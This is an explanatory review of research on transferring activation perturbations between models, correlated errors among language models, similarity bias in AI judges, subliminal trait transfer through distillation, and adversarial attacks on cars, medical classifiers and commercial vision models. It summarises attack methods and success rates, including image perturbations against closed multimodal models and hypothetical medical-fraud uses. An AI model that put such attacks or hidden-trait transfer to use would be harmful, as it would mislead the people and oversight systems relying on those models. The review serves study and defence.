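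Researchers still disagree about convergence. *Back into Plato's Cave (2026)* found that agreement on neighbours between vision and language models drops when the comparison includes millions of samples instead of 1,024, while agreement between models of the same kind stays stable. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply to Gröger and colleagues that the trend in CKA may have disappeared because of how Gröger and colleagues calibrated a maximum over layers. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure (2026)* calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus on what the models converge to.

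This evidence does not settle whether activation perturbations transfer, because rotating all of a model's activations changes neither their nearest neighbours nor the CKA score. Two models could score perfectly on both measures and still respond differently to the same added vector. Gupta and colleagues suggest that convergence might eventually let a single activation attack work on every model. That would require the models to share coordinates as well, or the attacker to have a way to translate between their coordinates.

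### Translating a direction from one model to another

Huh and colleagues recount that in 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi used a learned linear layer to connect the first layers of one image classifier to the last layers of another, and the combined network still worked well. In 2025 several groups used linear maps to transfer steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching (2025)* took vectors that change the language of the response and transferred them between two Gemma models of different sizes. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings (2025)* steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with vectors from smaller ones, and *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis (2025)* also mapped vectors from small models to large ones.

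These maps connect models that mostly come from the same family. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, translated between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. They recorded the activations of both models in a pair on 12,800 neutral texts and fitted a map

$$h_B(x) \approx M\,h_A(x) + b$$

A perturbation is a difference between two activations, so the constant $b$ cancels, and a direction $\delta$ in model A becomes $M\delta$ in model B. The researchers then steered B with the translated direction and, for comparison, with one computed on B itself. They adjusted the strength so that both changed B's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the translated directions had 44% to 93% of the effect of the directions computed on B.

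They also translated probes, which are directions that detect a concept instead of changing it. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, more than the steering directions in 11 of 12 comparisons. This gap is partly because the probes scored close to perfect, which compresses differences. On a scale without that ceiling, the probes kept 65% to 79% and beat the steering directions in 9 of 12 comparisons. The directions that detect a concept may therefore be more similar across models than those that change it, although errors in the maps could also account for some of the loss.

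Murphy and Brostow worked with directions that are closer to an attack. For each word $t$, they calculated

$$v_t = J^\top u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the set of weights with which the model scores the word, and $J$ describes how its final activation responds to small changes at an earlier layer, averaged over many texts. The result is an average gradient of the word's score. An attacker who wanted a model to answer "elephant" instead of "dog" would start with $v_\text{elephant} - v_\text{dog}$.

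Across 23 language models from five families, these directions formed similar patterns. Chance-corrected CKA between families reached 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 when the researchers shuffled the words. They then fitted a single rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to translate the directions of 300 other words. A translated direction raised and lowered the scores of unrelated words in much the same pattern as the target model's own direction, with a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.78. The paper's headline figure of 92% compares the rotation with the best linear map, and is not the share of the target model's own effect that survives.

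In those tests the added vector was about as long as the typical distance of an activation from the average, so the change was not small. The researchers used much smaller changes in Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model. They translated directions such as $v_\text{elephant} - v_\text{dog}$ from four language models, three of which had learned only from text, and added them to the vectors that represent parts of a photograph. Each vector moved by 8% of the typical length. The model then named the new object, such as the elephant, in 87% of tests, compared with 99% for directions from Qwen3-VL-2B itself. The photograph still showed the old object, so the translated directions had caused errors.

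The table compares translated directions with directions computed on the target model. The studies measure effects differently, so only comparisons within a row are exact.

| Study | What the direction changes | Models | Share of the target's own effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Becker | Truthfulness or sentiment | Between three language models | 44% to 93% |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Admitting not to know, on uncertain questions | Between three language models | 30% to 79% |
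| Murphy and Brostow | The object named in a photograph | Language models to Qwen3-VL-2B | 88% |
| Murphy and Brostow | The object drawn | Language models to SDXL, an image generator | 62% |
| Murphy and Brostow | The class score of an object | Language models to vision models trained without text | 23% |
| Murphy and Brostow | The score of a word | Vision models trained without text to language models | 20% |

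The last two rows show how much shared training data matters. Qwen3-VL and SDXL both learned from images paired with text. In the vision models trained without text, translation still worked far better than a rotation fitted on mismatched words, which had almost no effect. But about two thirds of the rise in a class's score also appeared in related classes, so the translated direction was often not specific to one object.

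Models with similar activations may not be sensitive to the same changes. Murphy and Brostow report that vision models trained without labels resemble language models in their activations, but not in the directions along which a change in activations alters the output. Measures of activation similarity, such as shared neighbours, could therefore wrongly suggest that two models share a weakness.

### What a learned map changes

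The conclusion that activation perturbations don't transfer is well supported only for vectors copied unchanged from one independently trained model to another. A learned map between the models can restore much of the effect, which means that the models share sensitive directions but represent them in different coordinates. Stevinson and colleagues found something similar in toy networks, where features overlapped in the same arrangement even though their coordinates differed.

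A map gives an outsider little new power, because fitting one requires the target's activations or gradients, and someone who has those can usually compute an attack on the target directly. Models derived from the same public model are a greater concern, because an attacker may not need a map to move between them. For example, if a retrieval system of the kind Fort described inserts database vectors into an adapted public model, someone who can write to the database might be able to compute a harmful vector on the public version and use it unchanged. This is an inference from Gupta and colleagues' work on 13 related models, which did not test it.

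It is also unclear how well a map would transfer the smallest perturbations that cause errors. Steering directions correspond to concepts that many models are likely to represent, whereas the smallest change that causes an error may depend on the particular weights of one network, like the perturbations Nakkiran built to fool only one classifier. Ordinary text also provides little data for fitting a map along directions in which ordinary activations hardly vary. Even for the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained only 13% to 47% of the variation in the target model's activations.

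None of these experiments searched for the shortest perturbation that changes one model's answer, then translated it and tested it on another model. Such a test would need a translated random vector of the same length for comparison, since the translation might turn almost any vector into one that affects the target model.

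## Errors that models share when nobody attacks them

Most people who rely on a model never face an attacker, so ordinary mistakes are a greater risk for them. A common safeguard is to compare the model's predictions with those of a second model. For example, a clinic might send a scan to a doctor whenever two models disagree about it. This catches a mistake only if the second model doesn't make the same one.

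If each model errs at a rate $p$ and their errors have a correlation $r$, they fail together at the rate

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

When each model has an error rate of $p = 0.1$, the probability that both err on the same case is 1% if their errors are independent and 5.5% (0.01 + 0.045) if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. In 1,000 cases, the first model makes 100 errors. The second model would get 90 of those cases right if its errors were independent, but only 45 at a correlation of 0.5.

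The errors of current models have a correlation close to 0.5. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mixture of mostly easy tests and 0.38 on a harder one.

### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Comparing two models' answers reveals a problem if they are wrong in different ways, but if both models give the same wrong answer, their agreement looks like confirmation. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. A question with four options has three wrong ones, so two models choosing among the wrong options at random would agree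 a third of the time.

On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no stated connection between the two models.

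These rates make the result of the redundancy example worse. Two models that err independently and choose at random among the wrong options would give the same wrong answer to 0.33% of four-option questions. If the models instead both err on 5.5% of questions and agree on 60% of those, they give the same wrong answer to 3.3%, ten times as many.

Adding more models may help less than one would expect from the pairwise figures. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong. In one case, all three fail on the first question, and each fails alone on one of the others. In a second case, each pair fails together on a different question, and all three get the fourth right. In both cases, every pair shares exactly one error and the pairwise correlation is zero, but only the first case has a question that all three models get wrong.

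Chen tested 67 models on 330 maths problems. All of them failed on 17 problems (5.2%), so a vote among the models could not have produced the right answer to those. The rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models was only about 2%. Because only 17 problems defeated every model, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

Voting can also fail when at least one model answers correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Shared errors may not be the only reason the vote did worse, since a simple vote also gives weak models as much influence as strong ones.

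### Models that judge other models and job applicants

Developers often use one language model to grade another, because human grading is slow and expensive. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these judges favour models that resemble them. The test needs a measure that separates similarity from accuracy, because two models that are both right 95% of the time agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated.

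Their measure, CAPA, starts from the probabilities $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ that two models give to each option $o$. The observed agreement is the chance that answers drawn from the two models match, averaged over all questions:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \text{average of } \sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

The expected agreement assumes that the models are independent. Each gives the correct option its average probability, $\bar p_1$ or $\bar p_2$, and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong options. For questions with $n$ options,

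$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1} \qquad\qquad \text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A CAPA score of 0 means the models agree only as often as expected from their accuracy. Suppose two models always put all their probability on one option, and each is right on 80% of four-option questions. The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is 0.42.

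Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the free-text answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. These higher scores are partly deserved, because a model that resembles a good judge is probably accurate too. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

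Shared errors explain at least part of this bias. A judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. The judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't recognise a correct answer to a question it gets wrong.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for a job. When each firm ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen at random and independently, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so their rejections were not necessarily errors. When each firm could hire only one person, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked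 better if all firms used the same model, because the favoured candidates could choose among several offers. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a shared algorithm makes people more likely to be excluded from a whole field, and consider the common objections to shared algorithms overstated.

### Whether better models share more errors

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same group. CAPA rose with accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 13 percentage points more of their shared errors than an average pair did. Coming from the same company added only 2 points.

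In tests from 2026, more capable models were also more correlated with each other, though not always. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models picked the better of two answers. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as between two Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07, so a weaker model may sometimes give a more useful second opinion than another leading one. The pattern was less clear on a second benchmark, where the Gemini models' errors were hardly more correlated than those of the open-weight models. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two less capable models from the same company.

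On a set of commonsense puzzles, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) found that failures overlapped most among weaker models. But it measured overlap as the number of questions both models failed divided by the number that either failed, and this ratio is higher for weak models even if their errors are unrelated. Two models that fail independently would score 0.33 if each failed half the time, and 0.05 if each failed 10% of the time.

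### Hard questions, faulty answer keys and common origins

Kim and colleagues' chance rate and CAPA both ignore differences in difficulty between questions. Suppose 80% of questions are easy, with an error rate of 2.5%, and 20% are hard, with an error rate of 40%. A model then errs on 10% of questions overall. If two such models err independently within each group, they fail together on 3.25% of questions, which is a correlation of 0.25. The difference in difficulty alone produces this correlation, even if the models have nothing else in common.

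Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each answer option its own difficulty. Most of the excess correlation between models shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative. However, they estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model had learned the same falsehood from the same websites, the question would just look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, these seemed hardly correlated. As they added models from other companies, they could see that some questions were hard mainly for OpenAI's models, and the correlation reappeared.

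The evidence therefore doesn't show how much of the agreement is due to question difficulty. Goel and colleagues think difficulty matters little for the trend with capability, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. But the cause hardly matters to someone who wants a reliable second opinion, because comparing two models' answers won't reveal an error they share.

People also tend to fail on the same hard problems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that people wrote independently for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In forecasting, language models' errors seem much more alike than people's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions,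 and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. The human range comes from other research, so the questions may have differed in how predictable they were. That could affect the comparison, because an outcome that nobody could foresee pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction and so raises the correlation.

A faulty answer key creates false shared errors, because every model that gives the correct answer is marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in numerical estimation questions. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions, and removing them changed the models' shared error by only 5.3%, so bad labels were not the main cause there. Bad labels could matter more for very accurate models. If 1% of labels are wrong, they can account for 10% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 90%, and 50% for a model that scores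 98%. Bad labels alone could therefore make errors look more alike as models improve.

A common base model makes errors only somewhat more similar. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, sharing a base design raised agreement on errors by about 8 percentage points. In Chen's tests, the average correlation on the easier mixture was 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 between families. On the harder test, it was 0.40 within a family and 0.38 between families. Most of the shared error therefore also appears between models with no known common base. Similar training data is a plausible reason, but comparing finished models can't prove it. Proving it would require training otherwise identical models on separate collections of text and comparing their errors on questions whose difficulty people had judged beforehand.

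### How a student model picks up its teacher's traits

Models can also become alike because one learns from another's outputs, a method called distillation. A student may copy a mistake that is visible in the teacher's text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that it can also acquire traits that the text doesn't mention, which they called subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

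1. Instruct a model to love a certain animal, such as owls. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue lists of random numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else.
3. Train a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of these lists. This is the student.
4. Train a control student on number lists from a model without the instruction.
5. Ask both students for their favourite animal.

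Students based on Qwen2.5-7B mentioned several target animals more often than control students. The effect was stronger for politicians. A control student mentioned Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while a student of a Trump-loving teacher mentioned him in about 78%. But preferences for elephants, dogs and tigers fell. The effect was also weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral.

Inspecting the data would not have revealed the problem. A simple classifier trained to distinguish the numbers generated by the teacher model that favored pandas from ordinary ones did barely better than chance.

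Cloud and colleagues also offered a theoretical explanation. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise it, a student that starts from the teacher's original weights and learns from its outputs moves in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change. A simplified derivation shows why. Suppose that fine-tuning changed the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$, and let $J(x)$ describe how the output for input $x$ responds to each weight. The teacher's output then changes by $J(x)\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its own change $\Delta_S$ satisfies

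$$\Delta_S = \eta\,\mathbb{E}[J(x)^\top J(x)]\,\Delta_T \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\,\mathbb{E}\,\|J(x)\Delta_T\|^2 \geq 0$$

This holds for any inputs, including lists of numbers. For example, suppose a model has two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, that both start at zero. Its preference for cats is $w_1$, and its output on a number task is $w_1 + w_2$. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises $w_1$ to 1, and its number output also rises to 1. If a student starts from the same weights and learns to imitate only the number output, both of its weights rise to 0.5, so it acquires half of the teacher's preference for cats. A different model whose number output depended on $w_2$ and $w_3$ could copy the same numbers without changing $w_1$.

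The theorem covers a small step and doesn't guarantee that the student will show the trait. It also doesn't directly cover a teacher that received an instruction instead of new weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* and found that the instruction acts much like adding one vector to the teacher's hidden activations, and that the student learns to add a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the effect almost disappeared. Their explanation also predicts poor transfer between different models, because these represent the same trait in different coordinates.

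### What teacher and student must have in common

Tang and colleagues tested which shared properties matter, using small models with known training histories. They trained many students with varied settings and counted those that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student. The table shows how much more likely those students were to name the animal than their matched controls were.

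| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger when students learn from numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap in larger models. After training on numbers from a Qwen teacher that favored cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent. The gap can disappear when students learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the tokens it chose.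 Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for same-model pairs in that setting.

The effect can also depend on how the student is trained and prompted. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, link it to LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model's weights instead of the weights themselves. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. One of their students named wolves in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt it had seen in training, but in 12.9% without a system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't always required.

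Skills affect whether a model's predictions are correct, and they can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a fondness for wolves. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was unusually good at counting letters answered unrelated questions. After training on those answers, a student with the same base model improved at letter counting by 16.8 percentage points, while a student based on Nemotron, a different model, hardly changed.

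A model trained on another model's labels doesn't copy every mistake in them. Goel and colleagues trained larger "student" models on labels from smaller "teacher" models. The teachers were right about 79% of the time, and the students reached about 82%. On questions that the teacher got wrong but the larger model could learn to answer when trained on correct labels, the students were still right 71.9% of the time. Students improved most when their errors had differed from the teacher's before training.

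## Tests on deployed and safety-critical systems

In most experiments so far, researchers gave an altered input directly to a model and recorded its output. Systems used in cars and hospitals add other steps. A camera records the object from a changing distance, software crops and rescales the picture, a tracker combines several frames, and a person may check the result. Any of these could undo the effect of a small perturbation. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that academics often study models in isolation, although in practice models are part of larger systems.

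### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it "speed limit 45". A camera may not record the faintest pixel changes, so they used visible stickers that resemble graffiti, which most people ignore. They built the two classifiers they attacked and computed the sticker patterns with full knowledge of the weights. They optimised each pattern over photographs from different distances and angles so that it would work from many viewpoints. They also penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce.

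The first classifier was 91% accurate on ordinary test images. It gave the stickered sign the chosen label in all 15 photographs taken from fixed positions and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour. The second classifier gave the sign its chosen label, "speed limit 80", in 80% of the photographs and 87.5% of the frames.

The researchers cropped each picture by hand, so these classifiers did not have to find the sign in the scene, as a real car must. With partly random crops, the first classifier gave a wrong label 90% of the time and the chosen wrong label 70% of the time. For the second classifier, the figures were 100% and 60%.

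Detectors, which both locate and label objects, proved harder to fool. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that these signs did not fool standard detectors. Eykholt and colleagues then extended their method to a detector, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) described the dispute and noted that attacks that work on digital images often fail on physical objects.

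### Published attacks on four commercial cars

Earlier tests of such attacks on commercial cars each used only one car model. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign and tried them on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed the attack patterns on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the patterns transferring to the cars.

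One car recognised stop signs, two recognised speed limits and one recognised both. With two source detectors, this gave ten combinations for each method, and the researchers drove each combination three times. RP2 in the table is the method of Eykholt and colleagues.

| Method | Success on the source detector, as reproduced | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on a car |
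|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 60.5% | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 84.5% | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 98.7% | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The cars recognised every unaltered sign. Two patterns succeeded, and both hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. Each method failed on that car when the researchers used the other source detector, and no pattern hid a speed limit sign from it. The method whose original paper reported the highest transfer rate failed on every car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

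Wang and colleagues think that one major reason is a form of memory in the cars' software. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. A car with this memory needs to detect a sign only once on the approach, so an attack that hides the sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. Suppose there are $n$ such moments, and the attack succeeds at each with probability $q$, independently of the others. Then

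$$P(\text{hide a real sign}) = q^n \qquad\qquad P(\text{plant a fake sign}) = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

With ten moments and $q = 0.9$, the attack hides the sign only 35% of the time. With $q = 0.5$, it hides a real sign 0.1% of the time, while an equally reliable attack plants a fake one 99.9% of the time. The difference would be smaller in practice because the moments are not independent. Stickers that work at 20 metres, for example, probably also work at 19. Even so, some attacks made with full knowledge of the model had success rates of about 50% to 90% by the usual measure, but 6.6% or less when Wang and colleagues accounted for the memory.

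The memory doesn't explain the differences between the cars, though. The car without it resisted all six stop-sign patterns, and two patterns fooled a car that had it. A poor match between the public detectors and the cars' own models probably matters too, since transfer between research models also depends heavily on the source model.

The tests can't rule out a modest success rate for any single combination, because an attack that works 30% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing three times in a row. The researchers also drove at only 5 miles per hour, on a parking deck in sunshine. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 miles per hour, so the software had more chances to detect the sign than it would in normal traffic. They tested only attacks that hide signs, although the memory should make fake signs easier to plant.

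Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because they added up the sales of five brands, including one they didn't test, and assumed that all of a brand's models behave alike. They also judged success by whether the car displayed the sign, so the experiment doesn't show how a driver or an automatic braking system would have reacted.

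### Medical images

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) attacked three classifiers they had modelled on leading medical systems of the time. The classifiers were trained to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and melanoma in skin photographs. All three were ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet.

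The attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.02 (an L-infinity limit), or about five steps of an 8-bit file if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attacker had either the classifier's own weights or a separately trained network of the same design. The researchers also tested visible patches, which work on any image. As a control, they pasted in patches from real images that the classifier most confidently assigned to the target class. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy.

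| Images | Eye disease | Collapsed lung | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Perturbed, attacker has the weights | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Perturbed, attacker has a similar network | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, attacker has a similar network | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Each classifier had only two possible answers, so an accuracy of 0% means the attacker could choose the answer for every image. An attacker who had to guess the classifier's design would probably do worse, because attacks on Mamede and colleagues' deepfake detectors transferred better between networks of the same design.

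When the attacker had a similar network, the classifiers' average confidence was 91% to 93% on perturbed images, close to the 90% to 96% on unaltered ones. A hospital that asked doctors to review only the cases in which the model was unsure would therefore have missed most of these errors.

Distance and lighting complicate attacks on cars but hardly affect attacks on medical imaging systems. Hospitals take images from standard positions with standard exposure, and a dishonest person who submits an image may be able to edit the file directly.

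Finlayson and colleagues also describe who might have a motive for such attacks. Many American doctors earn more when they perform more procedures, and the paper cites a Florida dermatologist who went to prison after more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. If an insurer required an algorithm to confirm that surgery was needed, such a doctor could perturb the images until the output supported surgery. A drug company could shift the measured size of tumours in a trial, and an insurer could suppress diagnoses that oblige it to pay for treatment.

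Swapping in another patient's image would be simpler than perturbing the original, but software could detect the swap because medical images are often as distinctive as fingerprints. A small perturbation preserves the identifying details. Someone committing fraud could also perturb only borderline cases, where specialists disagree and a human reviewer would struggle to prove anything was wrong.

These scenarios were hypothetical rather than documented cases. In *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection*, Pang and Li (2025) attacked the financial side directly by subtly altering insurance records to get them past a fraud detector, but this was also a demonstration. The image classifiers in the table date from 2018, so their figures should not be read as estimates for current medical models, especially those that combine images with text.

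### Commercial image services

According to *Communications of the ACM*, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a toy turtle in 2018 that Google's Cloud Vision service consistently classified as a rifle from various angles. This showed that a commercial service could be attacked, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often such attacks succeed.

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) measured how well attacks transfer to four cloud services. Without knowing anything about the services' models, they altered 200 photographs under 180 combinations of source network, training data and attack method, and sent the resulting 36,000 images to each service. They trained the source networks on photographs of only ten classes of object, although some had first been trained on all of ImageNet.

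Each service returned a list of labels with confidence scores. The researchers counted a misclassification when no sufficiently confident label matched the object. The average misclassification rate for attacks from ResNet source networks was 23.2% on Google, 19.3% on Baidu, 7.1% on Amazon and 6.4% on Alibaba's Aliyun. The researchers warn against using these figures to rank the services, because they mapped the labels by hand and used a confidence threshold of 50% for two services and 10% for the other two. The rates also include images that a service would have misclassified without any attack.

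The averages include many weak attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step method caused errors about 7 percentage points more often than projected gradient descent, which takes repeated steps and usually works better on the source model itself. The services also returned the source network's wrong label for 3% to 10% of the images, whereas Mao and colleagues say earlier work found that this "almost never" happened. However, a service could list the correct label alongside the wrong one.

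Researchers have since turned to closed models that describe images in words. They typically use only public models to compute a change to one photograph, meant to make the closed model describe it as if it showed another. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% across GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 1,000 pairs of photographs per model. The strongest earlier attack averaged 45.2% on the same models. On Luna, the new method raised the success rate from 25.0% to 55.7%, so a low success rate may show only that the attack was weak.

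These rates also depend on how closely the description has to match the target photograph. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) gives results for a strict similarity threshold of 0.9:

| Model | Success, standard mode | Success, thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.1% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0% | 4.6% |

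For Claude Opus 4.6, only 12.1% of the attempts passed the threshold, but the average similarity was 0.61, so many failed attempts probably still moved the description partway towards the target. Thinking before answering did not consistently protect the models.

Newer models aren't consistently more robust either. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. But in *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), the small GPT-5 models were more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models when asked whether an altered picture matched an altered caption. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) cites an earlier paper whose title claims a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. That figure is comparable with 66.7% only if both tests used the same images,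 perturbation budget and threshold.

The current rates are far higher than those on the cars, probably in part because these services receive the altered file directly rather than through a camera. But the tests measured descriptions of single images, and whether an error causes harm depends on what a person or another program does with the description.

### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, for evidence that anyone uses adversarial examples outside research. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations.

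The researchers then examined a deployed detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques known for decades.

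This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but it can't show that attackers never compute gradients, because the researchers looked only at pages that made the detector uncertain. A page built with a strong attack could make the detector confidently wrong, as in the medical experiments, and the experts would then never see it.

Apruzzese and colleagues also explain why attackers might not use such attacks. A spammer on Facebook has to get past several layers of filtering. The first layers block attacks that need many attempts, and few messages reach the layer where deep learning is most useful. Simple methods also take little effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and relied only on its knowledge of the subject. Spam can also look odd as long as it gets through, and *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) notes that real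 attackers need not keep their changes imperceptible.

Lists of "real-world" attacks can make the threat look larger than the evidence warrants. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews such cases, mostly from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE, and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that there is no concrete evidence of gradient-based attacks on systems that detect network intrusions, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

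### How much a lack of reports can show

The frequency of attacks matters because protection has a price. In the 2025 version of their paper, Raff, Benaroch and Farris compare an ordinary model of accuracy $A$ with a robust one that is less accurate by $z$. A share $p$ of all inputs are attacks, which always succeed against the ordinary model and never against the robust one, although it still makes its usual errors. If every error costs the same, the robust model is worth having only if

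$$z < pA$$

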